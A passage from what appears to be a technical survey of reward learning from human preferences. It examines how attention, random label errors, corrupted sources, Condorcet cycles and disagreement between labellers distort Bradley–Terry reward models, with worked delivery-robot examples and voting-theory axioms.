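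The bound for discounts is also very loose. In this example it limits the divergence to 3.6, but the actual divergence is about 0.00001. Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues leave log-concavity largely unexamined, and that rewards with similar parameters can lead to opposite policies. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates the log-concavity condition.

Their experiments are more encouraging, because small errors in the model of the human led to small errors in the inferred reward. These experiments used grid worlds and a simulated lunar lander, with artificial demonstrators that had false beliefs about the environment, were short-sighted or had too little practice. The researchers also trained a policy to imitate ten people playing the lander game, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the pad. As they moved the assumed model from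 near-optimal play towards this imitation, the reward error shrank steadily. But the only unknown in that game was the horizontal position of the landing pad, and the improved models had part of the right answer built in. The experiment shows that a better model helps in a simple problem, but it doesn't show how to find such a model.

### When attention varies

A wrong error model can also mislead a learner when every majority choice is correct. Xing studies people who pay more attention to some comparisons than to others, and writes the log-odds of a choice as

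log-odds = default + attention × true gap in reward.

The default covers anything that tilts the answer regardless of the options' values, such as the order in which they appear. The attention multiplier is zero if the person ignores the difference between the options, and grows as they examine it more closely. Xing bases the formula on rational inattention, an economic theory in which people weigh the benefit of a better choice against the cost of acquiring information. In that theory, the optimal choice probabilities have this form, with the attention multiplier equal to one divided by the cost of information. In the Bradley–Terry model, the default is zero and attention is the same for every pair.

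Suppose three reports A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0. A is long and careful, while B and C are short, so comparisons with A take more effort and people come close to guessing in those comparisons. For a small number ε, the log-odds are as follows.

| Pair | True gap | Attention | Log-odds | Choice of the better report if ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | ε | ε | 52.5% |
| A over C | 2 | ε/2 | ε | 52.5% |
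| B over C | 1 | 5ε | 5ε | 62.2% |

The majority is right about every pair. But the log-odds violate the cycle condition, so no Bradley–Terry scores match all three. When the gaps are small and each pair appears equally often, the best fit is close to the one that minimises the squared errors in the log-odds. With C's score fixed at 0, the scores a and b must satisfy

2a − b = 2ε and 2b − a = 4ε,

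which gives a = 8ε/3 and b = 10ε/3. The reward model ranks B above A, although A is better and most people say so.

The reversal happens because, as in the example of the three strategies, the option with the most wins gets the highest score. In 100 comparisons of each pair with ε = 0.1, A wins about 105 times and B about 110 times, because B beats C so often. More data of the same kind would only increase the learner's confidence in the wrong ranking. The learned reward depends partly on which questions the engineer asks, so a different mix of questions could correct the ranking. For small ε, the equations put A first if A and B are compared more than twice as often as each of the other pairs.

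A learner that knows about attention can't simply estimate it from the answers. Suppose the customer picks an on-time parcel over a late one 60 per cent of the time, which means log-odds of about 0.4. All of these explanations fit:

| True gap in reward | Attention | Default in favour of the on-time parcel |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 1.4 |

Xing proves that for any reward and any levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the choice probabilities exactly. This is a small version of Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, with attention and defaults in the role of the planner. If we rule out defaults, any reward that agrees with the majority on every pair still fits, given the right levels of attention. So when attention is unknown, the learner can infer only a ranking, without the cardinal information that errors seemed to provide.

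In one of the table's first two rows, the parcels are nearly equal in value, and in the other they differ greatly but the customer barely notices. Xing argues that the unnoticed differences matter most for safety, since a fluent answer with a subtle flaw may look nearly as good as a sound one. A learner that asks about pairs with evenly split votes, because it expects to learn most from them, may choose the pairs that people are least able to judge.

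Low attention also makes answers much less informative. To determine which of two options is better when the true gap is δ, with attention β, no default and an error probability of at most α, a learner needs at least

2(1 − 2α)² / [βδ × tanh(βδ/2)]

answers, which is about 4(1 − 2α)²/(βδ)² when βδ is small. For a gap of 1 and a 5 per cent chance of error, this is at least 4 answers with attention of 1, about 320 with attention of 0.1 and about 32,000 with attention of 0.01. If people can raise their attention from 0.1 to 1 by spending ten times as long on each comparison, a few careful answers are worth more than many quick ones.

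Response times may help to tell a near-tie from an unnoticed difference. Xing analysed an existing experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true gap between the two bars' distances from the target was known. The slope relating this gap to the log-odds of the choice, which corresponds to attention, varied sixfold between people. A single choice carried almost no information about the size of the gap (0.0001 bits), while the response time carried 0.035 bits. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest. However, a person comparing two long reports rather than two angles might answer quickly because the choice is easy or because they have given up.

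### Random flips

Errors that strike all comparisons equally do less damage. Suppose people click the wrong button with probability f, whatever the options are. If the true choice rate is q, the recorded rate is

½ + (1 − 2f)(q − ½).

With a flip rate of 0.2, choice rates of 0.9 and 0.6 become 0.74 and 0.56. Every rate moves towards one half by the same proportion, so the majority choice in each pair stays the same for any flip rate below one half. If every pair appears equally often, the options also keep their order by number of wins, so a Bradley–Terry fit ranks them the same way. Random flips alone can't cause the reversal in Xing's example.

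They do distort the gaps. Rates of 0.9 and 0.6 imply gaps of 2.20 and 0.41, but the recorded rates imply gaps of 1.05 and 0.24, so the larger gap appears to be 4.3 times the smaller one instead of 5.4 times. No recorded rate can exceed 0.8, so a comparison between two outcomes can never show a gap larger than 1.39, however bad one of them is. A learner could therefore greatly underestimate how bad a disaster is. The effect is mild for the robot's customer. The recorded rates would be 64 per cent for on time over late and 73 per cent for late over broken. These rates put the late parcel 63 per cent of the way from broken to on time instead of 67 per cent, and the robot would still take the road.

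A learner that knows the flip rate can undo the distortion by solving the formula for q. The correction needs more data because flips shrink the differences it relies on. When the options are close in value, it takes about 1/(1 − 2f)² times as many answers, which is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 0.2 and 25 times as many at 0.4. If the learner assumes the wrong flip rate, some distortion remains. For example, if the true rate is 0.2 and the learner assumes 0.1, it converts an observed rate of 0.74 into 0.80 instead of the correct 0.90. If it assumes 0.3, it gets an impossible rate of 1.1.

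Christiano and colleagues corrected for random answers by including a flip rate of 5 per cent in their model. A learner could also estimate the rate from the data if people were known to follow the logistic curve otherwise, because flips break the cycle condition in a predictable way. Uneven attention breaks the condition too, so a violation doesn't show which kind of error caused it. Even when random errors preserve the ranking, they can harm training if data is limited, as they did in Yu's simulated lander.

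### Guarantees when some answers are corrupt

Other methods assume a limit on the amount of error rather than a fixed pattern of errors. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes several. R³M treats bad labels as outliers and requires their number to grow more slowly than the data set. Mandal and colleagues allow a fixed share of the comparisons in an existing data set to be corrupt, and use a pessimistic policy that is safe only if the data cover the relevant behaviour.

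Shi and colleagues study a learner that collects preferences during training. In each of K rounds, it makes one run with its current policy and one with a fixed reference policy. M sources, which could be people, experts or automated judges, each name the better run. An ideal judge would prefer the current policy's run with some probability, and each source's probability may differ from the ideal judge's. The differences can depend on the runs and on everything that happened before, but for each source their sizes must add up to at most ω over the K rounds.

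Leaving out logarithmic factors and the complexity of the reward, the total regret of their algorithm is at most about

√(K/M) + ω

when the learner knows how the environment works. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee less than about the larger of the two terms. Extra sources reduce the regret from random noise but not the regret from systematic error, so they stop helping much once ω exceeds √(K/M). If the learner also has to discover how the environment works, it incurs a further regret that extra sources don't reduce, because they all judge the same runs.

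The proof that regret of order ω is unavoidable uses two actions. Suppose there are K = 10,000 rounds and ω is 100. One action is as good as the reference, and an ideal judge would prefer the other 51 per cent of the time, but every source answers at random. Each source is then wrong by at most 0.01 per round, or 100 in total, which is within the limit set by ω. The learner can't tell which action is better, so in at least one of the two possible cases it loses an average of 0.005 per round, or 50 in total.

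Ignoring the errors can be much worse. Shi and colleagues give an example in which a learner that treats every answer as honest has a regret of about ω√K. With 10,000 rounds, four sources and ω = 10, the formulas give about 1,000 for this learner and 60 for their algorithm, ignoring constant factors. A few bad answers about unfamiliar runs mislead the first learner, and its optimism then leads it to keep choosing those runs. Their algorithm gives less weight to answers about runs whose comparisons it can't yet predict well, so a few bad answers have less influence.

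The limit on total error is a strong assumption. With ω = 10 over 10,000 rounds, a source's choice probability may be wrong by only a tenth of a percentage point on average. A steady bias of 2 percentage points would add up to a total error of 200. If 20% of answers are flipped at random, a choice probability of 0.9 becomes 0.74, and the total error would be 1,600 if every comparison were like that. For any constant bias, ω grows in proportion to the number of rounds K, and the average regret per round need not shrink. The guarantee therefore suits sources that are occasionally wrong or become more accurate over time, but not people who always prefer longer answers.

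The theorem also assumes a known link function, a restricted class of rewards, and sources whose random errors are independent given the two runs. It measures regret using the probability that an ideal judge prefers the robot's run to the reference run, rather than expected return. Yu's gamble usually wins but loses on average. With logistic errors, an ideal judge would still prefer it to a guaranteed 0 about 66 per cent of the time, so a learner could take the gamble every time and have no regret by this measure.

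The algorithm also needs an upper limit on ω before it starts, and its guarantee fails if the true value is higher. Shi and colleagues suggest √(K/M) as a default, which worsens performance only slightly when the sources are good. No one can tell from the answers whether this limit is high enough. In the two-action example, the sources' answers look the same whether the actions are equally good or the answers hide a real difference.

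## Inconsistent preferences and disagreement between people

The learners described so far assume that all the answers reflect one reward function, even if the people giving them are careless or mistaken. But a group's answers may not fit any single reward function, even if each person has consistent preferences and answers every question correctly.

### How consistent people produce a cycle

Three customers share the delivery robot and rank three delivery times.

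| Customer | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Morning | Afternoon | Evening |
| Second | Afternoon | Evening | Morning |
| Third | Evening | Morning | Afternoon |

Two of the three people prefer morning to afternoon, two prefer afternoon to evening, and two prefer evening to morning. No reward function can match all three majorities, because morning would have to score higher than afternoon, afternoon higher than evening, and evening higher than morning. Voting theorists call this a Condorcet cycle.

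If a learner pools the answers, the log-odds in each comparison are ln 2. They sum to 2.08 around the cycle, but a Bradley–Terry reward requires a sum of zero. The best fit gives all three times the same score. Equal scores would be fair if the customers cared equally about delivery times. If the first customer's rewards are instead 10, 5 and 0 from best to worst, and the others' are 2, 1 and 0, morning has the highest total by far, but the learner cannot infer this from the answers.

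If three people each rank three options at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings produce a cycle, or 5.6 per cent. More options create more chances for a cycle. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, cite a proof that with only three labellers, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. Cycles are rarer among real people, whose rankings usually have more in common than random ones. A cycle among poor responses does little harm if there is a Condorcet winner, a response that a majority prefers to each of the others.

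A single person can have circular preferences too. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky offered people pairs of gambles from a series ranging in small steps from a 7 in 24 chance of $5 to an 11 in 24 chance of $4. Some chose the larger prize when the two gambles were neighbours in the series, but the better chance of winning when they came from opposite ends. No reward function fits these circular choices. A reward function does fit each of the three customers, so if the data recorded who gave each answer, a learner could avoid the cycle by fitting a separate reward function to each customer.

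Anonymous answers don't show whether one person is inconsistent or several people disagree. A single customer who followed one of the three rankings at random each day would produce the same choice rates as the three customers together. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) treats both cases as hidden context, meaning anything that affects an answer but is missing from the reward model's input.

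### Cycles in Chatbot Arena votes

Xing measured how large such cycles are in votes from Chatbot Arena. The data contained 57,477 comparisons between 64 chatbots. Xing left out ties, which made up 31 per cent of the comparisons, and kept only pairs of chatbots with at least 100 decisive votes. The largest connected group had 32 chatbots, 74 pairs and 15,001 decisive votes.

Xing then split the log-odds into a part that a set of scores can reproduce and a remaining cyclic part. The cyclic part made up 4.2 per cent of the total squared size. Sampling noise alone would produce some cycles, so Xing simulated 2,000 data sets in which a Bradley–Terry model was exactly true. The cyclic share averaged 2.5 per cent in the simulations, and was rarely as large as in the real data (p = 0.008).

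The result is fairly sensitive to how the data are treated. Requiring at least 50 votes per pair raises p to 0.046, and counting each tie as half a win for each chatbot raises it to 0.06. The cycles could also reflect disagreement between voters, uneven attention, or a mixture of prompts that suit different chatbots. The platform chose which chatbots to compare, and another choice might have given a different result.

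The cycles are small. The best-fitting scores predict choices worse than the observed choice rates do by 0.0034 bits per comparison, or about 0.0013 bits after correcting for noise. When choice rates are near one half, a loss of 0.0013 bits corresponds to an error of about 2 percentage points in the predicted rate. The loss for the three customers' cycle is 0.082 bits per comparison, about 60 times the corrected figure.

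One score per chatbot is therefore nearly enough to predict these votes. This is only weak evidence about reward models, which score individual responses, because averaging a chatbot's results over hundreds of prompts could hide cycles among responses to a single prompt. A reward can also fit the data well and still be wrong, as the example of the late parcel with the charming apology showed.

### A target that needs no reward

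*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that most theory in the field uses a link function, which forces preferences to be transitive whether or not people's preferences are. One alternative is to give up on finding a reward. For arbitrary preferences, Wang and colleagues look for a von Neumann winner, a policy that wins at least half the time against any other policy. If p(y) is the probability that the policy picks option y, then for every option z,

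sum over y of p(y) × P(y chosen over z) ≥ ½.

For the three customers, picking each delivery time with probability one third meets this condition. Against a robot that always delivers in the morning, this policy ties when it picks morning, wins one third of the votes when it picks afternoon, and wins two thirds when it picks evening, for an average of one half. If there is a Condorcet winner, the policy that always picks it is the von Neumann winner.

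A von Neumann winner exists even when majority preferences are cyclic. The proof uses a game in which two players each pick an option, and a player's payoff is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers that player's option. The payoffs always add up to 1, so by the minimax theorem each player has a strategy, possibly random, that guarantees the value of the game. The players' positions are identical, so that value is one half.

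The proof also suggests how to compute the winner. Wang and colleagues give each player a separate copy of the environment and look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither player gains by changing alone. If preferences depend only on the final states, each player can run an existing algorithm for rewards that change from round to round, with the other player's current policy determining the reward. If preferences depend on whole trajectories, the learner needs a more complicated algorithm. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) applies the same game to language models, using a preference model that takes two responses and estimates the probability that a random person prefers one to the other. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that adding the usual penalty for moving away from a reference policy gives the game a unique equilibrium.

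The von Neumann winner can make choices that look odd. Suppose four of ten customers have the first ranking in the table above and three have each of the others. The von Neumann winner delivers in the morning 40 per cent of the time, in the evening 40 per cent and in the afternoon 20 per cent, even though seven of the ten customers prefer morning to afternoon. If it replaced the afternoon deliveries with morning ones, a robot that always delivers in the evening would get 56 per cent of the votes against it.

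The von Neumann winner has a more serious problem, which is that it ignores how much people care. With two options, it always picks the one that 51 per cent prefer, even if the other 49 per cent care far more. It also ignores the size of gains and losses in gambles, because it compares two policies by how often each one produces the preferred outcome. It would therefore always take Yu's gamble, which usually wins but loses on average.

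Dropping the reward does not solve the problem of attention either. Xing notes that a learner without a reward function can estimate cyclic choice rates correctly, but those rates may still not show which option people would prefer after careful thought.

### What one reward does with many people

Most developers still fit a single reward to everyone's answers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every such training objective implicitly defines a rule for collective decisions. The rule for Bradley–Terry fitting is the Borda count, as in the earlier example of three strategies. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this holds for any hidden context if the learner has unlimited data, sees every pair equally often and can give each option its own score.

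They also show how Borda scores relate to average utility. An option's Borda score is, in effect, the average of its percentile in each person's ranking, and converting utilities to percentiles shrinks extreme values. In their example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of the students come from wealthy families and would slightly prefer not to read about grants for low-income students. If mentioning the grants lowers utility by 1 unit for 80 per cent of students and raises it by 50 units for the rest, the average gain is 9.2, but the reward model learns to favour answers that omit them. The same shrinking can be useful when a small group has extreme and harmful preferences.

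Even when people disagree, the learned reward ranks options by average utility if hidden context adds an independent random amount to each option's utility, drawn from the same well-behaved distribution for every option. The grants example does not meet this condition because the large differences between students all concern one option. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always recover the ranking by average utility from anonymous, error-free comparisons, even with unlimited data.

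The Borda count also gives people a reason to answer dishonestly. With two points for a first place and one for a second, the ten customers give morning 11 points, afternoon 10 and evening 9. The three customers who like morning least could rank evening above afternoon, their real favourite. Evening would then win with 12 points, and they would get their second choice instead of their last. Theorems that assume correct answers do not account for this motive, which exists even if every customer knows what they want.

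Siththaranjan and colleagues propose fitting a distribution of scores to each response, so that a wide distribution indicates disagreement. They tested this on data in which some labellers had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, with no record of which criterion each had used. On prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safeguards, a standard reward model scored the harmful response higher 25 per cent of the time. A model that scored each response by the low end of its distribution did so 13 per cent of the time. Its accuracy on ordinary questions of helpfulness was 66 per cent, compared with 68 per cent for the standard model. Using the low end suits this case because the disagreement came from harmful content, but elsewhere it could suppress a response that a minority badly needs.

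### Unanimous and majority preferences

Voting theorists judge rules by axioms, conditions that any reasonable rule should meet. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, apply two of them to reward learning:

- Pareto optimality: if everyone prefers one option to another, the learned reward must rank it higher.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the learned reward must produce that ranking.

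The Borda count meets the first but not the second. Suppose three of five customers rank morning first, afternoon second and evening third, while the other two rank afternoon first, evening second and morning third. The majority ranking is morning, afternoon, evening. But morning gets 6 Borda points and afternoon gets 7, so a Bradley–Terry fit puts afternoon first. Whether this is a mistake depends on how strong the customers' preferences are. If the gap in utility between first and second choice equals the gap between second and third, and is the same for every customer, afternoon also has the highest total utility.

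Violations of Pareto optimality are harder to defend, and Ge, Halpern and colleagues prove that they occur when the reward is a weighted sum of features. In a delivery example of their construction, six of ten customers value speed and packaging equally. The other four dislike speed, perhaps because of the noise, and don't care about packaging. Everyone compares three deliveries.

| Delivery | Speed | Packaging | Order for the six | Order for the four |
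|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | Best | Worst |
| B | 1 | 1 | Middle | Middle |
| C | 0 | 0 | Worst | Best |

By symmetry, the best Bradley–Terry scores put B halfway between A and C. The only weights that give such scores are about 0.27 for speed and exactly 0 for packaging. The learned reward therefore ranks a delivery that is 0.1 slower than C, but has 0.2 more packaging, below C. Yet the six prefer this delivery to C because the packaging outweighs the delay, and the four prefer it because it is slower.

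Adding that comparison to the data does not always help. Ge, Halpern and colleagues show this by giving every option a near copy. Because an option and its near copy have almost the same features, comparing them hardly affects the fit, and the other comparisons still determine the weights. The result holds for a wide class of convex loss functions, including the Bradley–Terry loss. They also construct a voting rule for linear rewards that meets both axioms, but it replaces the usual loss-based training with a combinatorial procedure.

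Pareto optimality can fail even with more flexible reward models. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, prove this for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, given suitable limits on their parameters. For linear rewards, they restore Pareto optimality, under further assumptions, by controlling the data so that the differences between compared options all have the same length and point equally often in every direction. Majority consistency can fail even under these conditions.

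Hollender and Kraiczy treat principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness, rather than people, as the voters. Pareto optimality matters more in that setting because a handful of principles will all rank two responses the same way far more often than thousands of people will. A violation would mean the reward favours a response that is both less helpful and more harmful.

### When each pair has one labeller

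Xiao and colleagues argue that RLHF works well in practice, despite violating such basic axioms, because developers usually have only one person label each pair. They prove that if exactly one person compares every pair of responses to a prompt, and the reward model can assign any score to each response, the fitted model satisfies pairwise majority consistency and ranks a Condorcet winner first whenever one exists. This is because each response's score then depends on how many other responses it beats, and a Condorcet winner beats them all.

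The "majority" in this theorem is the one person who labelled the pair. Suppose each pair of delivery times is shown to one of the five customers above, chosen at random each time. Morning beats each of the other two times with probability 0.6, so it comes first only 36 per cent of the time. Afternoon comes first 40 per cent of the time, and otherwise the recorded answers form a cycle and all three tie. The fit follows the recorded answers, but these often differ from what most customers want. Reward models also generalise across similar prompts, which in effect pools answers from different people and again produces something like the Borda count.

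Pareto optimality still fails under this kind of labelling, because a single labeller's answer about a pair counts as unanimous. If three recorded answers form a cycle, all three options get the same score, even though the recorded answer for each pair favours one option over the other.

Xiao and colleagues also propose a remedy for developers who can afford several labellers per pair, which is to take a majority vote on each pair and fit the reward to the winners. If every labeller ranks all the responses and each response's score can be set independently, this method satisfies both axioms and ranks a Condorcet winner first. It amounts to the Copeland rule, which ranks options by the number of majority contests they win.

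| Method | Pareto optimality | Pairwise majority consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, free scores, every pair equally often | Yes | No |
| Bradley–Terry, linear reward | No | No |
| Bradley–Terry, linear reward, evenly spread comparisons (Hollender and Kraiczy) | Yes, under further assumptions | No |
| Bradley–Terry, free scores, one labeller per pair (Xiao and colleagues) | No | Yes, for the recorded answers |
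| Majority votes, free scores (Xiao and colleagues) | Yes | Yes |
| Majority votes, linear reward (Ge, Halpern and colleagues) | No | Yes |

The price of taking majority votes is that the learner loses the information about reward gaps that choice rates can provide.

### Learning the average reward

A developer who wants to serve everyone equally might aim for the average of people's rewards. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that anonymous comparisons can't reveal even the ranking of options by average reward if there are at least two types of people. This extends the impossibility result from Siththaranjan and colleagues to people who make Bradley–Terry errors. Knowing the pattern of errors, which was enough to identify one person's reward, is therefore not enough for a mixture of people.

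Their example has three equally common types of reader, who judge summaries of different lengths.

| Type | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Short and long summaries have the highest average reward. But readers choose a long summary over a medium one only 49.7 per cent of the time, because type A readers can't choose the long one more than 100 per cent of the time, however strongly they prefer it. Standard training therefore ranks medium summaries first, although no type strongly favours them.

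The result also depends on which options the developer includes. Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards from answers to 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. Changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could change the Borda ranking for 306 of the questions, and the top choice for 136. More data wouldn't remove this dependence, because these frequencies affect what the learner converges to.

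Knowing more about the labellers helps. If one reader of each type compares the same two summaries, the learner can keep only the cases in which all of them agree. For Bradley–Terry readers, the odds that everyone prefers long rather than medium are

[P_A × P_B × P_C] / [(1 − P_A)(1 − P_B)(1 − P_C)] = exp(sum of the three gaps in reward),

where each P is the probability that a reader of that type chooses long. Here the gaps are 3, −1 and −1, which sum to 1, so unanimous answers favour long by 2.7 to 1. However, all three readers agree in only 9 per cent of cases. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any method that trains the policy directly on such data and reliably finds the best one must discard every disagreement. Fitting a separate reward for each type and averaging them avoids this waste, at the cost of training several models.

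Averaging also requires a common scale. As with a single customer, choice rates determine only β times the reward. If the learner assumes that everyone has the same β, people who answer more consistently will seem to care more, and their preferences will get more weight in the average.

### Richer representations expose more disagreement

A reward model can give two responses different rewards only if its internal representation distinguishes them. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* splits the model's excess loss, relative to a predictor that knows the exact choice rates, into two parts. The embedding loss comes from distinctions that the representation misses. The agreement cost comes from choice rates that no reward can reproduce, given the distinctions the representation does make.

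Suppose a reward model for the three customers represents morning and evening identically. Two thirds of the answers favour morning over afternoon and one third favour evening over afternoon, so the answers split evenly under this representation. A constant reward fits that split perfectly, and the whole loss of 0.082 bits per comparison is embedding loss. A representation that distinguishes all three times has no embedding loss, but the answers then form a cycle, so the best reward is still constant. The same 0.082 bits are now agreement cost.

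*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* proves that, as a representation becomes richer, a lower bound on the embedding loss falls and a lower bound on the agreement cost rises. In experiments with simulated preferences and people's ratings of jokes and sushi, the total loss was often lowest for a representation of intermediate size. The higher loss at large sizes presumably reflects limited data or imperfect training, since cycles alone can't explain it. A reward model can always ignore an extra distinction, so with unlimited data, perfect training and no limit on how it turns the representation into scores, a richer representation can't make the best fit worse.

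Unlike describing the responses in more detail, including the customer's identity in the reward model's input removes the cycle, because the model can then learn the three consistent rankings separately. The developer must then decide explicitly how to weigh the customers against each other, a choice that is implicit when one reward is fitted to pooled answers.
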